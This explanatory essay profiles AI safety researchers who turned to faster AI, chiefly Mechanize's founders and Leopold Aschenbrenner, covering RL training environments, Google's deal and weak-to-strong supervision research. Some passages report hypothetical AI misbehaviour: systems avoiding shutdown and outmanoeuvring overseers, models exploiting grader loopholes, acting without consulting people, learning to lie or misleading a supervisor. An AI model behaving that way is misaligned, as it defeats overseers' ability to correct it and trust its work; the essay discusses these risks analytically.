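# AI safety researchers who became advocates of faster AI or of a race to AGI

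## Who counts as a safety-funded researcher who turned to acceleration?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at reducing large-scale risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The field has non-profits, funders, training programmes and online forums, and the larger AI companies employ safety teams. A few people who worked in these institutions or received their funding have since argued publicly that advanced AI should arrive sooner, or that the United States should build it before China does. The best-documented cases are Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who left the forecasting organisation Epoch AI in 2025 to found the automation company Mechanize, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* and runs an investment fund of the same name.

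### The worry about advanced AI

Safety researchers worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and still more about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best people in every field. Alignment means making such a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who compares an aligned AI to a human assistant trying their hardest to do what their employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction or botch a task, because Christiano's definition concerns only what the assistant is trying to do.

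The argument that an unaligned AI could be catastrophic runs roughly as follows. A very capable system could in principle have aims that people would find worthless or repugnant, a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and it may score well because it shares their aims or because good behaviour in training serves some other aim. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which by looking inside the model. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, so a capable system has a reason to seek them and to avoid being switched off, whatever its final aim. Once it can outmanoeuvre its overseers, they can no longer correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, attributes nearly all the lethal danger to this last step, because people would have to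 succeed on "the first sufficiently-critical try". The worst result on this account is extinction. In a milder one, people survive but have no further say in what happens.

Critics object most strongly to the inference that something is likely because it is possible. Commenters on Belrose's essay argued that Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility, and that nobody can use it to predict which goals training will produce. A defender of the argument replied that developers don't know what goals would emerge in a superintelligence and can't steer them, so a good result would be a matter of luck. Much of the later disagreement between the safety field and the people who left it stems from this dispute.

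According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, more than a thousand people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter in 2023 calling for an AI pause of at least six months. That May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety on the "risk of extinction from AI".

### Who pays for safety work

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, has supplied much of the AI safety field's money and staff. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the funder that comes up most often in this story. GiveWell (2017) records that it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017. According to Coefficient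 Giving (2025), the couple has given more than $4 billion with its help, to causes from malaria to farm animals, and it first supported AI safety in 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy names both AI safety and the effective altruism community among the beneficiaries. The same donors have thus funded both the research and the movement that many of the researchers came from.

Philanthropists fund AI safety for an old economic reason. A company that makes its models more capable gets the reward quickly and keeps it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. Competing companies therefore spend too little on safety, and Coefficient Giving concludes that philanthropists should make up the difference. By this reasoning, a safety grant that ends up equipping someone to build more capable AI could be worse than wasted, since it adds to work the market already rewards.

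Smaller funds and programmes pass the money on to individuals. *April 2023* (2023), a Long-Term Future Fund report on its recent grants, lists $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with established ones. A team of four that had started in the programme also received $167,480 to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000, mainly because of her research at SERI MATS, to found an organisation for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

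Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the dishonesty project, considered whether it would help with alignment if it succeeded and how likely this team was to succeed. Those are sensible questions about a research grant, but they don't cover how soon the recipients think AI should come or what they might do with their skills after the money runs out.

Safety teams inside AI companies are partly outside this system because the companies pay them. Aschenbrenner, who had earlier worked at the philanthropic FTX Future Fund, joined one such team at OpenAI in 2023. The team worked on what OpenAI called "superalignment", or how to steer systems far smarter than any person. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*, explains why existing methods might not be enough. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings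 of a model's answers shape its later behaviour, but people may not be able to judge the answers of a system they cannot follow.

### Four things that pass for acceleration

"Accelerationist" can describe someone who wants AI sooner everywhere, wants one country to have it first, does capabilities work, or invests in AI. A person may do any one of these without the others.

Acceleration in the strict sense means believing that advanced AI should arrive sooner than it otherwise would, or working to make that happen. Racing means trying to build it before a rival does. A country can try to win a race without making AI arrive sooner. Suppose that, without government intervention, American companies would build AGI in 2032 and Chinese companies in 2034. If the American government keeps advanced chips out of China and delays Chinese AGI to 2037, the first AGI still arrives in 2032, but the American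 lead grows from two years to five. If the Americans then spend three of those years on safety, AGI arrives in 2035, later than it otherwise would have.

This picture wrongly treats the rival's effort as fixed. A government that believes it is in a race may spend more and hurry, which would bring both dates closer. So someone who favours racing without wanting AI sooner can still bring it sooner. This may be part of what bothers Aschenbrenner's critics. One of Goldman's sources said that many people agree with his arguments but disapprove of "stoking the U.S.-China race".

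Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more, and it can bring AGI sooner even if the people doing it have no opinion about when AGI should arrive. It is also hard to separate from safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models both better behaved and far more useful, and Belrose concludes from examples like this that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable". A definition that included everyone whose research had improved a model would include a good part of the safety field.

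Investing in AI is even weaker evidence of wanting it sooner. Someone who buys a chipmaker's shares on the stock exchange usually buys them from another shareholder, so the chipmaker receives nothing directly. The buyer is betting that AI will be valuable, and may even dread its arrival. The investment does give the buyer a financial interest in how events turn out. For example, Carl Shulman, a forecaster whom Goldman describes as having deep ties in the safety field, is director of research at Aschenbrenner's fund. His job there is evidence of a bet on AI, but it does not by itself show that he wants AI sooner or wants any country to win.

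Mechanize's founders want to automate the whole economy as soon as possible, and they do capabilities work, building simulated tasks on which AI models can train. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must stay ahead in the AI race, and his fund buys shares in companies likely to profit from AI.

### A test, and the people who fail it

A workable test is whether a person with a documented background in AI safety later argued publicly for faster AI or for winning a race to AGI, or founded a company to pursue either goal. The background can be safety funding, a safety training programme or a job in safety.

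The test relies on records because beliefs are hard to establish from outside. Even whether Epoch AI was ever a safety organisation is disputed. A grant shows that a safety funder paid for someone's work, but not that the person ever accepted the argument for danger, so "turned" may be too strong a word for some of those who meet the test. The test also leaves out people who went from safety training into ordinary capabilities jobs and never published a view on timing, and they may be the larger group. The three Mechanize founders and Aschenbrenner are the clear cases, and four people are a small sample for any claim about the field as a whole.

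The test also excludes enthusiasts for speed who have no background in safety. Effective accelerationism, which Dodds describes in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* as a movement that wants to free technology and capitalism from restraint, is a separate phenomenon. Founders of frontier labs who cite safety as a motive are also a different case, because they say they build AI in order to make it safe. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, said that the only way he knew to solve alignment was "iterating our way through it".

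Nora Belrose is harder to classify. Her work clearly received safety funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, to support her interpretability work, and categorised the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The safety non-profit FAR.AI, on its page *Nora Belrose*, credits her with work on decoding a language model's intermediate predictions and on tricking a superhuman Go program into serious blunders. She has also become a prominent critic of the field's pessimism. With Quintin Pope, she launched a website called "AI Optimists" and wrote an essay arguing that AI is easy to control. The essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

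Yet Belrose opposes a pause on safety grounds. She argues that chips would keep improving during a pause, by a factor of at least sixteen over ten years, and that developers could use the whole gain at once when the pause ended. AI would then advance too abruptly for anyone to find and fix its faults. She calls such sudden leaps in capability "very scary" and attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to them. She also argues that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that a world authority strong enough to prevent this might become a permanent tyranny.

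Nora Belrose meets the funding criterion but not the advocacy one. She argued against a pause, which means favoring an earlier date for AI than if the pause happened. But acceleration means bringing AI sooner than it would otherwise come, and no government had imposed a pause when she wrote, so opposing one left the date unchanged. She also stayed in the field. EleutherAI lists her as its head of interpretability, and ML Anthology's bibliography *Belrose, Nora* lists her publications on the subject into 2026.

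The case for including Pope is weaker. ML Anthology lists him as Belrose's co-author on a 2024 paper about how neural networks learn, but that doesn't show he had a safety grant or a safety job. Even a grant would not be enough to include him, because the view he shares with Belrose is about how hard AI is to control. Someone optimistic about control might well go on to want AI sooner, but that would need a separate argument.

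Beren Millidge changed sides in the sense that he changed jobs. According to his curriculum vitae, he was head of research at Conjecture, a London alignment company, from September 2022 to May 2023. He managed four full-time researchers and two interns there, working mainly on the interpretability of language models. He then spent about two months as one of four cofounders of Apollo Research, where he helped with its first fundraising and hiring, and left in July 2023 to start Zyphra, which develops AI models. Conjecture's funding included a philanthropic grant of $72,827 from the Long-Term Future Fund for a workshop that brought alignment researchers together with AI researchers and entrepreneurs from Japan.

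Millidge now describes Zyphra as "an open superintelligence company", and its work is plainly capabilities work. But its stated mission is about ownership. Zyphra objects that a few providers control the most advanced AI, and it wants people and organisations to be able to own and adapt models themselves. Its principles do include "Grow and accelerate together", under the heading of partnership, but with no argument about when superintelligence should arrive or which country should have it. In its announcements, Zyphra calls the goal "human-aligned superintelligence". Millidge therefore meets the employment criterion but not the advocacy one, unless building powerful models counts as arguing for speed. That rule would also include much of the technical staff of every leading lab.

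## How did three Epoch AI researchers come to found Mechanize, and what became of it?

Unlike Millidge, the founders of Mechanize called for faster AI development on the day they launched their company. All three came from Epoch AI, which Tamay Besiroglu, Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues set up in 2022 to measure and forecast AI progress. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which some of them had already written, found that the computation used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and about every twenty months before that. Besiroglu, who had worked at MIT and at the forecasting platform Metaculus, became Epoch's associate director. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had both written for LessWrong, joined as researchers.

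The three worked together on *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a check on an influential study from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind's researchers had used three methods to estimate how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text, and one method gave a different answer from the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and a colleague recovered the data from a chart in the original paper, refitted that method's equation and got a result that agreed with the other methods. They also noticed that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 experiments to justify margins of error as narrow as those it reported, but had probably run fewer than 500.

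Two other projects are more directly connected to Mechanize. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI that could replace human workers might speed up economic growth about tenfold. A company can copy an AI worker as fast as it can buy hardware, so extra output could pay for extra workers, who would produce still more output. They found such growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because regulation or production bottlenecks might hinder it. In 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original and very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for it, and all three future founders contributed. A computer can check the answer to each problem, and Mechanize would later try to make office work checkable by computer too.

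### The launch

On 17 April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a startup that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to make possible "the full automation of the economy". They expected that this would probably bring explosive growth, much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine, and they wanted these "as soon as possible". This is acceleration in the strict sense, and the announcement did not mention beating China or any other rival.

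Barnett and his co-founders also expected AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, while some others in the industry expect most of it to come from "geniuses in a data center" making scientific discoveries. They thought the models of the time could not yet do ordinary jobs because the models were unreliable, handled long material badly and could not carry out long plans without going astray.

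Barnett and his co-founders measured their market by wages, which they put at about $18 trillion a year for American workers and around $60 trillion for workers worldwide. Those sums are a fair measure of how much work there is to automate, but a poor guide to what anyone could earn by automating it. If several companies offered AI that did a job for a tenth of the wage, competition would push the price towards that tenth, and customers would keep most of the saving. Mechanize also reaches those customers only indirectly, because it sells training material to the companies that make the models.

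The backers named in the announcement include the investors Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; Marcus Abramovitch; and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, which is the kind of company that buys what Mechanize makes.

The launch angered many people in AI safety, some of whom felt that their field had paid for the founders' training. Others objected to the plan itself, which would put nearly everyone out of work if it succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett responded that the plan is justified if society becomes wealthier overall, because the gain outweighs the harm from lost jobs.

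### How a model learns from a simulated job

Mechanize sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are bundles of simulated tasks with automatic graders. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial, error and reward. Mechanize compares each task to a take-home assessment that an employer might give a job applicant. Leading AI companies use the environments to train or measure their models.

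This example is invented, but its pitfalls come from Mechanize's own account of the work. A model has to add a button to a hotel's booking website so that guests can download their bookings as a spreadsheet. It starts with a copy of one fixed version of the website's code, in an isolated computing environment that the trainer can reset for every attempt. The site appears in six languages, so its programmers keep all the visible text in translation files. They also document every web address through which other programs can send the site requests. The prompt mentions neither practice, though a careful new employee would notice both from looking around.

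The model can use a command line, edit files, and run the site to see what breaks. It reads and writes code, runs it, gets an error message and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times, until it ends the attempt. The trainer runs several attempts from the same starting point, and they turn out differently because the model's choices are partly random.

The grader then scores them, partly with ordinary software tests that start the finished site, download a spreadsheet and compare it with the bookings that should be there. These tests are dependable but can check only what their programmer foresaw. So a second AI model uses a rubric to review the code, checking whether the button's label is in the translation files and whether the guide has a new entry. This method is more flexible but less consistent, since the model may mark the same work differently on another day. Mechanize uses both methods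 together.

Suppose a working download earns 0.6, each of the two habits earns 0.2, and the model makes four attempts. One attempt does everything and scores 1.0. Two produce a working download but follow neither habit, so they score 0.6 each. In the last, the model puts the label in the right place but breaks the download and skips the guide, so it scores 0.2.

The training program uses these scores as the reward when it changes the model. In the method the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the program subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The average here is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the best attempt gets about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the two in the middle get zero. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices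 in the best attempt slightly more likely and those in the worst slightly less so. It never shows the model a correct solution. Because the program rewards each attempt as a whole, it also encourages pointless steps in good attempts, and these accidents average out only over many tasks.

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a task if every attempt gets the same score, because every difference from the average is then zero. This happens when the task is so hard that the model always fails, or so easy that it always succeeds. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) therefore expected developers to train a model first on recordings of professionals at work, so that it would occasionally succeed, and then to use reinforcement learning. Mechanize also found that its new engineers usually underestimated the models, so it advised them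 to take their first idea for a task and make it "ten times harder".

A typical task takes an engineer about a week to build, and most of that time goes into fixing the grader. Mechanize describes one grader that checked whether a model had chosen a particular name for a setting, though nothing in the task revealed that name. In another task, the model had to submit its work to the project's main copy, but it made a separate copy and submitted the work there. The grader looked only at the original and gave the model zero. Training on tasks like these would penalize a model for good work. The engineers write little code and mostly direct AI coding agents, so current models help build the tasks used to train later models.

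There is good evidence that the basic method works for programming. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a training process of this kind to a freely available model with 72 billion parameters. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 11% to 39%. It also solved 35% and 31% of the problems in two batches from another benchmark. But these are all programming tasks, and the founders' ambition depends on whether such training carries over to other kinds of work.

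Parts of this capabilities work look like safety work. Mechanize likes its tasks to expose failures such as a model responding to an ambiguous instruction by making an important decision without asking the people concerned, who would not have approved. A model that learns to ask first is both more useful and easier to control. But training can also make a model less useful and harder to control, because it rewards the model for finding a loophole in the grader.

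### Ten thousand years of homework

Erdil and his co-founders thought the training environments of 2025 were too crude to produce a competent employee. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, they compared training in them to learning the trade without internet access or the ability to work with more than two people at once. Models became good at the narrow tasks they were trained on but poor at anything else. The founders blamed a shortage of good training data and saw no need for a new kind of algorithm. They wanted Mechanize to end that shortage and so "accelerate progress toward a fully automated economy".

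In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated how much data that would take. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could handle many tasks from a few examples, where earlier models had needed separate training for each one. It gained this ability mainly through scale. The founders expected reinforcement learning to produce the same ability once developers trained models in thousands of varied environments.

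The founders started from DeepSeek's R1, whose reinforcement learning used about 600,000 mathematics problems and about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. At five minutes per problem, a person would need 50,000 hours to do them all, or nearly six years without sleep. Leading developers were using roughly a thousand times as much computation on the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To use that much on reinforcement learning, with the same computation per task as R1, a developer would need a thousand times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years' worth. The founders rounded this up to 10,000 years and compared it to the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

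The estimate's weakest assumption, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledged, is that developers will keep using each task about as often as DeepSeek did. If they let a model attempt each task ten times as often, they would need only a tenth as many tasks to use the same computation. The comparison with Windows is also loose, because the six years run day and night, and R1's problems would take 25 working years of 2,000 hours each. Neither point changes the conclusion much, because nobody could write that many tasks by hand at one per engineer per week.

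Their solution was "replication training". A developer gives the model a detailed specification of existing software, has it write a program that behaves identically, and checks the result against the original. Existing software could supply many such tasks, much as existing text supplied training data for language models. The founders admitted that good tests would still take a lot of engineering, that programmers rarely copy existing software exactly, and that a model trained this way might still be bad at management or at planning outside software. They doubted that replication training would be the last step to full automation, but hoped it would lead to the next one.

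Mechanize published an example of such a task in May 2026. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes a task in which a model must write an emulator, a program that can run games made for Nintendo's old Game Boy Advance handheld console. The model must write it from scratch in the programming language Rust, and it must run in a web browser. The model has 24 hours, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

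The console suits automatic grading because it has no clock or other source of randomness, so a game that receives the same button presses at the same moments does the same thing every time. The grader replays a recorded series of presses, enough to get through a game's first few levels, on both the model's emulator and an accurate one called Mesen2, and compares their pictures frame by frame. Other tests cover sound and the finer behaviour of the hardware, but Epoch AI explains that the replayed games count most towards the score. Epoch now charts the results of this test, which its former researchers created.

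Yang and colleagues offered GBA Eval as a sample of careful grading and warned against reading the rankings as a measure of general programming ability. They had complained that public benchmarks contain tests that reject correct answers and others that a model can pass by finding the solution online. Their own task is not entirely free of the second problem, since Mesen2's code is public and a model may have seen it, or something similar, in training. The task also has an unusually exact definition of success. A year earlier, Erdil and colleagues had written that it is hard to grade whether a model can satisfy a customer who doesn't quite know what they want, or whether its code will still be easy to maintain years later. GBA Eval shows that a machine can grade a long project when there is a perfect answer to compare it with, which most office work lacks.

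For this reason the founders expected software engineering to be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI would start to automate and one of the last it would finish automating. They expected AI to take over writing code well before it took over deciding what to build and coordinating the people who want it.

Some observers doubt that better environments will produce the promised leap. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* examines the claim that companies have so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, and that performance will jump once they get good ones. Its author already thought a burst of unusually fast progress from this source was less likely than before. One reason for doubt is that environments have been improving all along, so their improvement is already part of the trend. Companies like Mechanize may be needed just to keep progress at its usual pace.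 They would still speed up progress compared with a world without them, but by much less than the phrase "GPT-3 moment" suggests.

### The Google deal

Mechanize announced on 24 April 2026 that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, including the new money, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. If all of the money bought new shares at that price, the investors got less than 2% of the company. Distill Intelligence lists the investors as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot. Other accounts of the fundraising list Friedman, Collison and Patel, who had been backers since 2025. Mechanize had about 35 staff at the time.

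In early August Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, explains that Google would hire some of the staff to evaluate and develop Google's models, and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology, rather than buy the company. ifeng reported that Mechanize would continue to exist and own what it had made. The price was at least three times Mechanize's April valuation, and came to more than $40 million per employee, including those Google would not hire.

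Many companies had adopted Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, and many people in the industry thought Google's were worse, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Mechanize was small, but it had spent a year studying how the best coding models fail, so it was worth more to Google than its revenue would suggest.

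Google had also made similar deals before. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reported that it agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for licensing rights and leading staff from the coding startup Windsurf, without taking a stake in the company. In May 2026 it agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license technology from Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). One attraction of such deals is that they may avoid merger review by competition authorities, although Britain's regulator treated Microsoft's 2024 hiring of staff from the startup Inflection as a merger, and then cleared it.

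On 11 September 2026 Business Insider reported that the Mechanize deal was complete. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind since August. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly joined him there. Most of the recruits work on mid-training, the stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its final refinement. Guive Assadi now runs what remains of Mechanize, which expects to continue its other business.

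The final terms appear to be undisclosed. Sina describes them as public but gives only the $1.5 billion from the August talks, when the sum could still change. It is also unclear where the other two founders, Erdil and Barnett, work. Sina says Mechanize lost its "founding team," which suggests that they have left too, but it names a new employer only for Besiroglu.

Because the deal's licence is non-exclusive, what remains of Mechanize can still sell the same environments to every leading developer. But much of the company's skill lay in knowing how to build tasks and why models fail at them, and some of the people with that skill now work only for Google. This helps Google against its rivals, which may have to get their tasks elsewhere. Whether the deal brings about the full automation that Mechanize's founders want any sooner depends on how easily Google could have hired other people to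 do the same work.

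## Why did Leopold Aschenbrenner move from alignment research to arguing for an American race?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States cannot stop building AI, mainly because of China, which Mechanize's founders did not mention when they announced their company. He reached that position from inside the safety field, and traces of it appear in what he wrote before he joined OpenAI.

### From grant-making to OpenAI

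Goldman reports that Aschenbrenner, who was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. He co-founded the university's effective altruism chapter, then joined the small team at the FTX Future Fund, where his colleagues included William MacAskill, a founder of the movement. The fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Some of that money belonged to FTX's customers, though there is no evidence that anyone at the fund knew.

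Four months later Aschenbrenner published a blog post called *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. He thought many of the 300 were doing theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest were improving techniques that would fail on superhuman ones. He put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad from AI within 20 years at about 5%. But he thought alignment was solvable if the best engineers worked on it with the urgency of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

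In the post, he called for more safety work, but he also made two remarks that point towards his later argument. He worried that ambiguous test results might lead people to block a superhuman AI when they ought to deploy it, "e.g. to beat China". In a footnote, he wrote that he was especially worried about global authoritarianism. He held both views before he worked at an AI company, so they cannot have come from his time at OpenAI.

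Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that the team would have four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, make sure it was trustworthy, and run it on a vast scale to align superintelligence.

### Can a weak supervisor train a strong model?

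Aschenbrenner's post had called for experiments on existing models that resemble the hard problem. He was soon a primary author of a paper on one such experiment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small AI model to represent the human supervisor and a large one to represent the superhuman AI.

They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, inevitably with some mistakes. Then they trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. If the large model trained on the small model's labels gets 75%, it has recovered half of the gap. If it recovered none of the gap, it would have done only as well as the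 small model.

The large models nearly always beat their teachers, probably because they already knew a good deal about the task and the labels only had to bring it out. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the figure was only about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers were almost useless to much larger students. The researchers got better results by using a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one.

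The results were worst on the task closest to actual alignment work, predicting which of two answers people will prefer. The "reward model" does this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. On this task the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the main remedies Burns and colleagues used for the other tasks did not fix this. They concluded that human feedback alone would probably not be enough to align superhuman models, but that researchers could make progress on the problem now.

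The experiment was also easier in some ways than supervising a superhuman model. The large models had been trained on plenty of human-level work, so human-level ability was easy to draw out, but nobody has written superhuman work to train a future model on. A future model will also have detailed knowledge of people, and might learn to predict its supervisors' answers instead of giving its own best one. And no student in the experiment was trying to mislead its teacher, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, found that the quality of the weak teacher remains one of the main limits, and that a student trained for too long can copy its teacher's faults.

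### The dismissal

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. According to Goldman, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he called "totally normal" at the company then. He believed the real reason he was fired was an earlier memo that described OpenAI's protection against foreign theft as "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI replied that the security concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", and disputed many of his statements about its security and his departure.

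The superalignment team broke up within weeks, after both its leaders left. Its four-year effort had lasted less than one.

Aschenbrenner published his 165-page series in June 2024 and launched his investment fund at about the same time. His one direct explanation of how his mind changed is in the chapter *The Project*, where he writes that he normally distrusts heavy government involvement in technology and felt the same way about AGI "until I joined an AI lab". The companies struck him as ordinary startups that could not be responsible for something so dangerous.

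### The argument for an American project

The case that Aschenbrenner makes in *Situational Awareness* comes down to six steps.

1. AGI is near. He called it "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and expected automated researchers to turn it into superintelligence within about a year, through an intelligence explosion in which AI systems keep improving their successors.
2. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
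3. China could match the United States, by building more power stations and data centres and by stealing American methods or finished models.
4. Private companies cannot protect those secrets from a determined state.
5. The American government must therefore lead the effort, in alliance with other democracies.
6. A comfortable lead would give the democracies time to get alignment right. A close race would give them none.

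Aschenbrenner presents the government project mainly as a forecast. He expected some version of it by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with AI companies working for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. But he also recommends it, calling it "the only sane" option.

In the chapter *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner still calls the control of much smarter systems "an unsolved technical problem" and says that failure could easily be catastrophic. An AI that learns by trial and error to make money may learn to lie and commit fraud, because those strategies sometimes work. During an intelligence explosion, developers might go in under a year from systems they can supervise to systems they cannot understand at all. He thinks the problem is solvable, however, and says that misaligned AI is probably not the greatest danger. He worries more about new weapons, wars and permanent dictatorship. That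 ranking does much to explain why he favors a race, since winning one can reduce the risk of a foreign dictatorship, while reducing the risk of misalignment requires care.

His view of using early AI systems to help align later ones did change between the post and the essay. In 2023 he was embarrassed that this was the field's best idea and thought it should be "Plan B or Plan E". In 2024 he called much the same idea the default plan and thought it had "a pretty reasonable shot" at working, though he admitted in a footnote that muddling through was in some sense a terrible plan.

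He is also willing to slow down in some cases. He would delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion if safety required it, and give a large share of computing power to alignment. He wants developers to hold off as long as possible on training that rewards a model for the final outcome of a long task, because it seems likely to produce undesirable long-term goals. Mechanize's business is building long tasks for roughly that kind of training, so Aschenbrenner and Mechanize's founders would disagree about how to train the next model, even though both reject a pause.

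In the last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he dismisses both "doomers" and effective accelerationists and says that America must lead without making a catastrophic mistake. But his idea of leading includes rapidly expanding American power production and data centres now so that the United States can slow down later.

### Would a lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War, which he describes in *The Free World Must Prevail*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one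 to three years could give as large an advantage.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country that can still destroy a few cities after losing every battle can deter an attacker with far better technology, so the attacker's advantage would have to be almost perfect, and the attacker would have to be sure of it. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage warheads in advance, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

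Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap. If military power grew gradually with AI, rivals could roughly keep up through their own projects, or interfere before the leader was too strong. Factories and armies also take time to change. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore most plausible for attacks that need little manufacturing, such as cyberattacks, and least plausible for destroying a whole nuclear arsenal.

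### Can China match or steal it?

The security premise has better evidence. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner quotes a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if that were its top priority, even if a private company did its best to protect them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND that similarly found companies may be unable to prevent such theft without government help. An article in War on the Rocks, published after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, still described American labs as critically vulnerable.

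Aschenbrenner thinks the theft of methods is even more urgent, because a clever training technique can help as much as making a computing cluster ten times larger, and one employee could explain it in a conversation. Strict security might slow each company by 10%. No company will accept that slowdown alone, but he argues that the country would do better to keep its lead at 90% of the speed than to move at full speed and have everything stolen.

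Better security would also lengthen the American lead without bringing AGI any closer. But Jordan argues in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* that if nobody could steal a model, the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others, which would make the race more desperate. Being first would be worth much less if theft were easy. He overlooks the terrorists and small dictatorships that could also steal a model, which Aschenbrenner fears as well.

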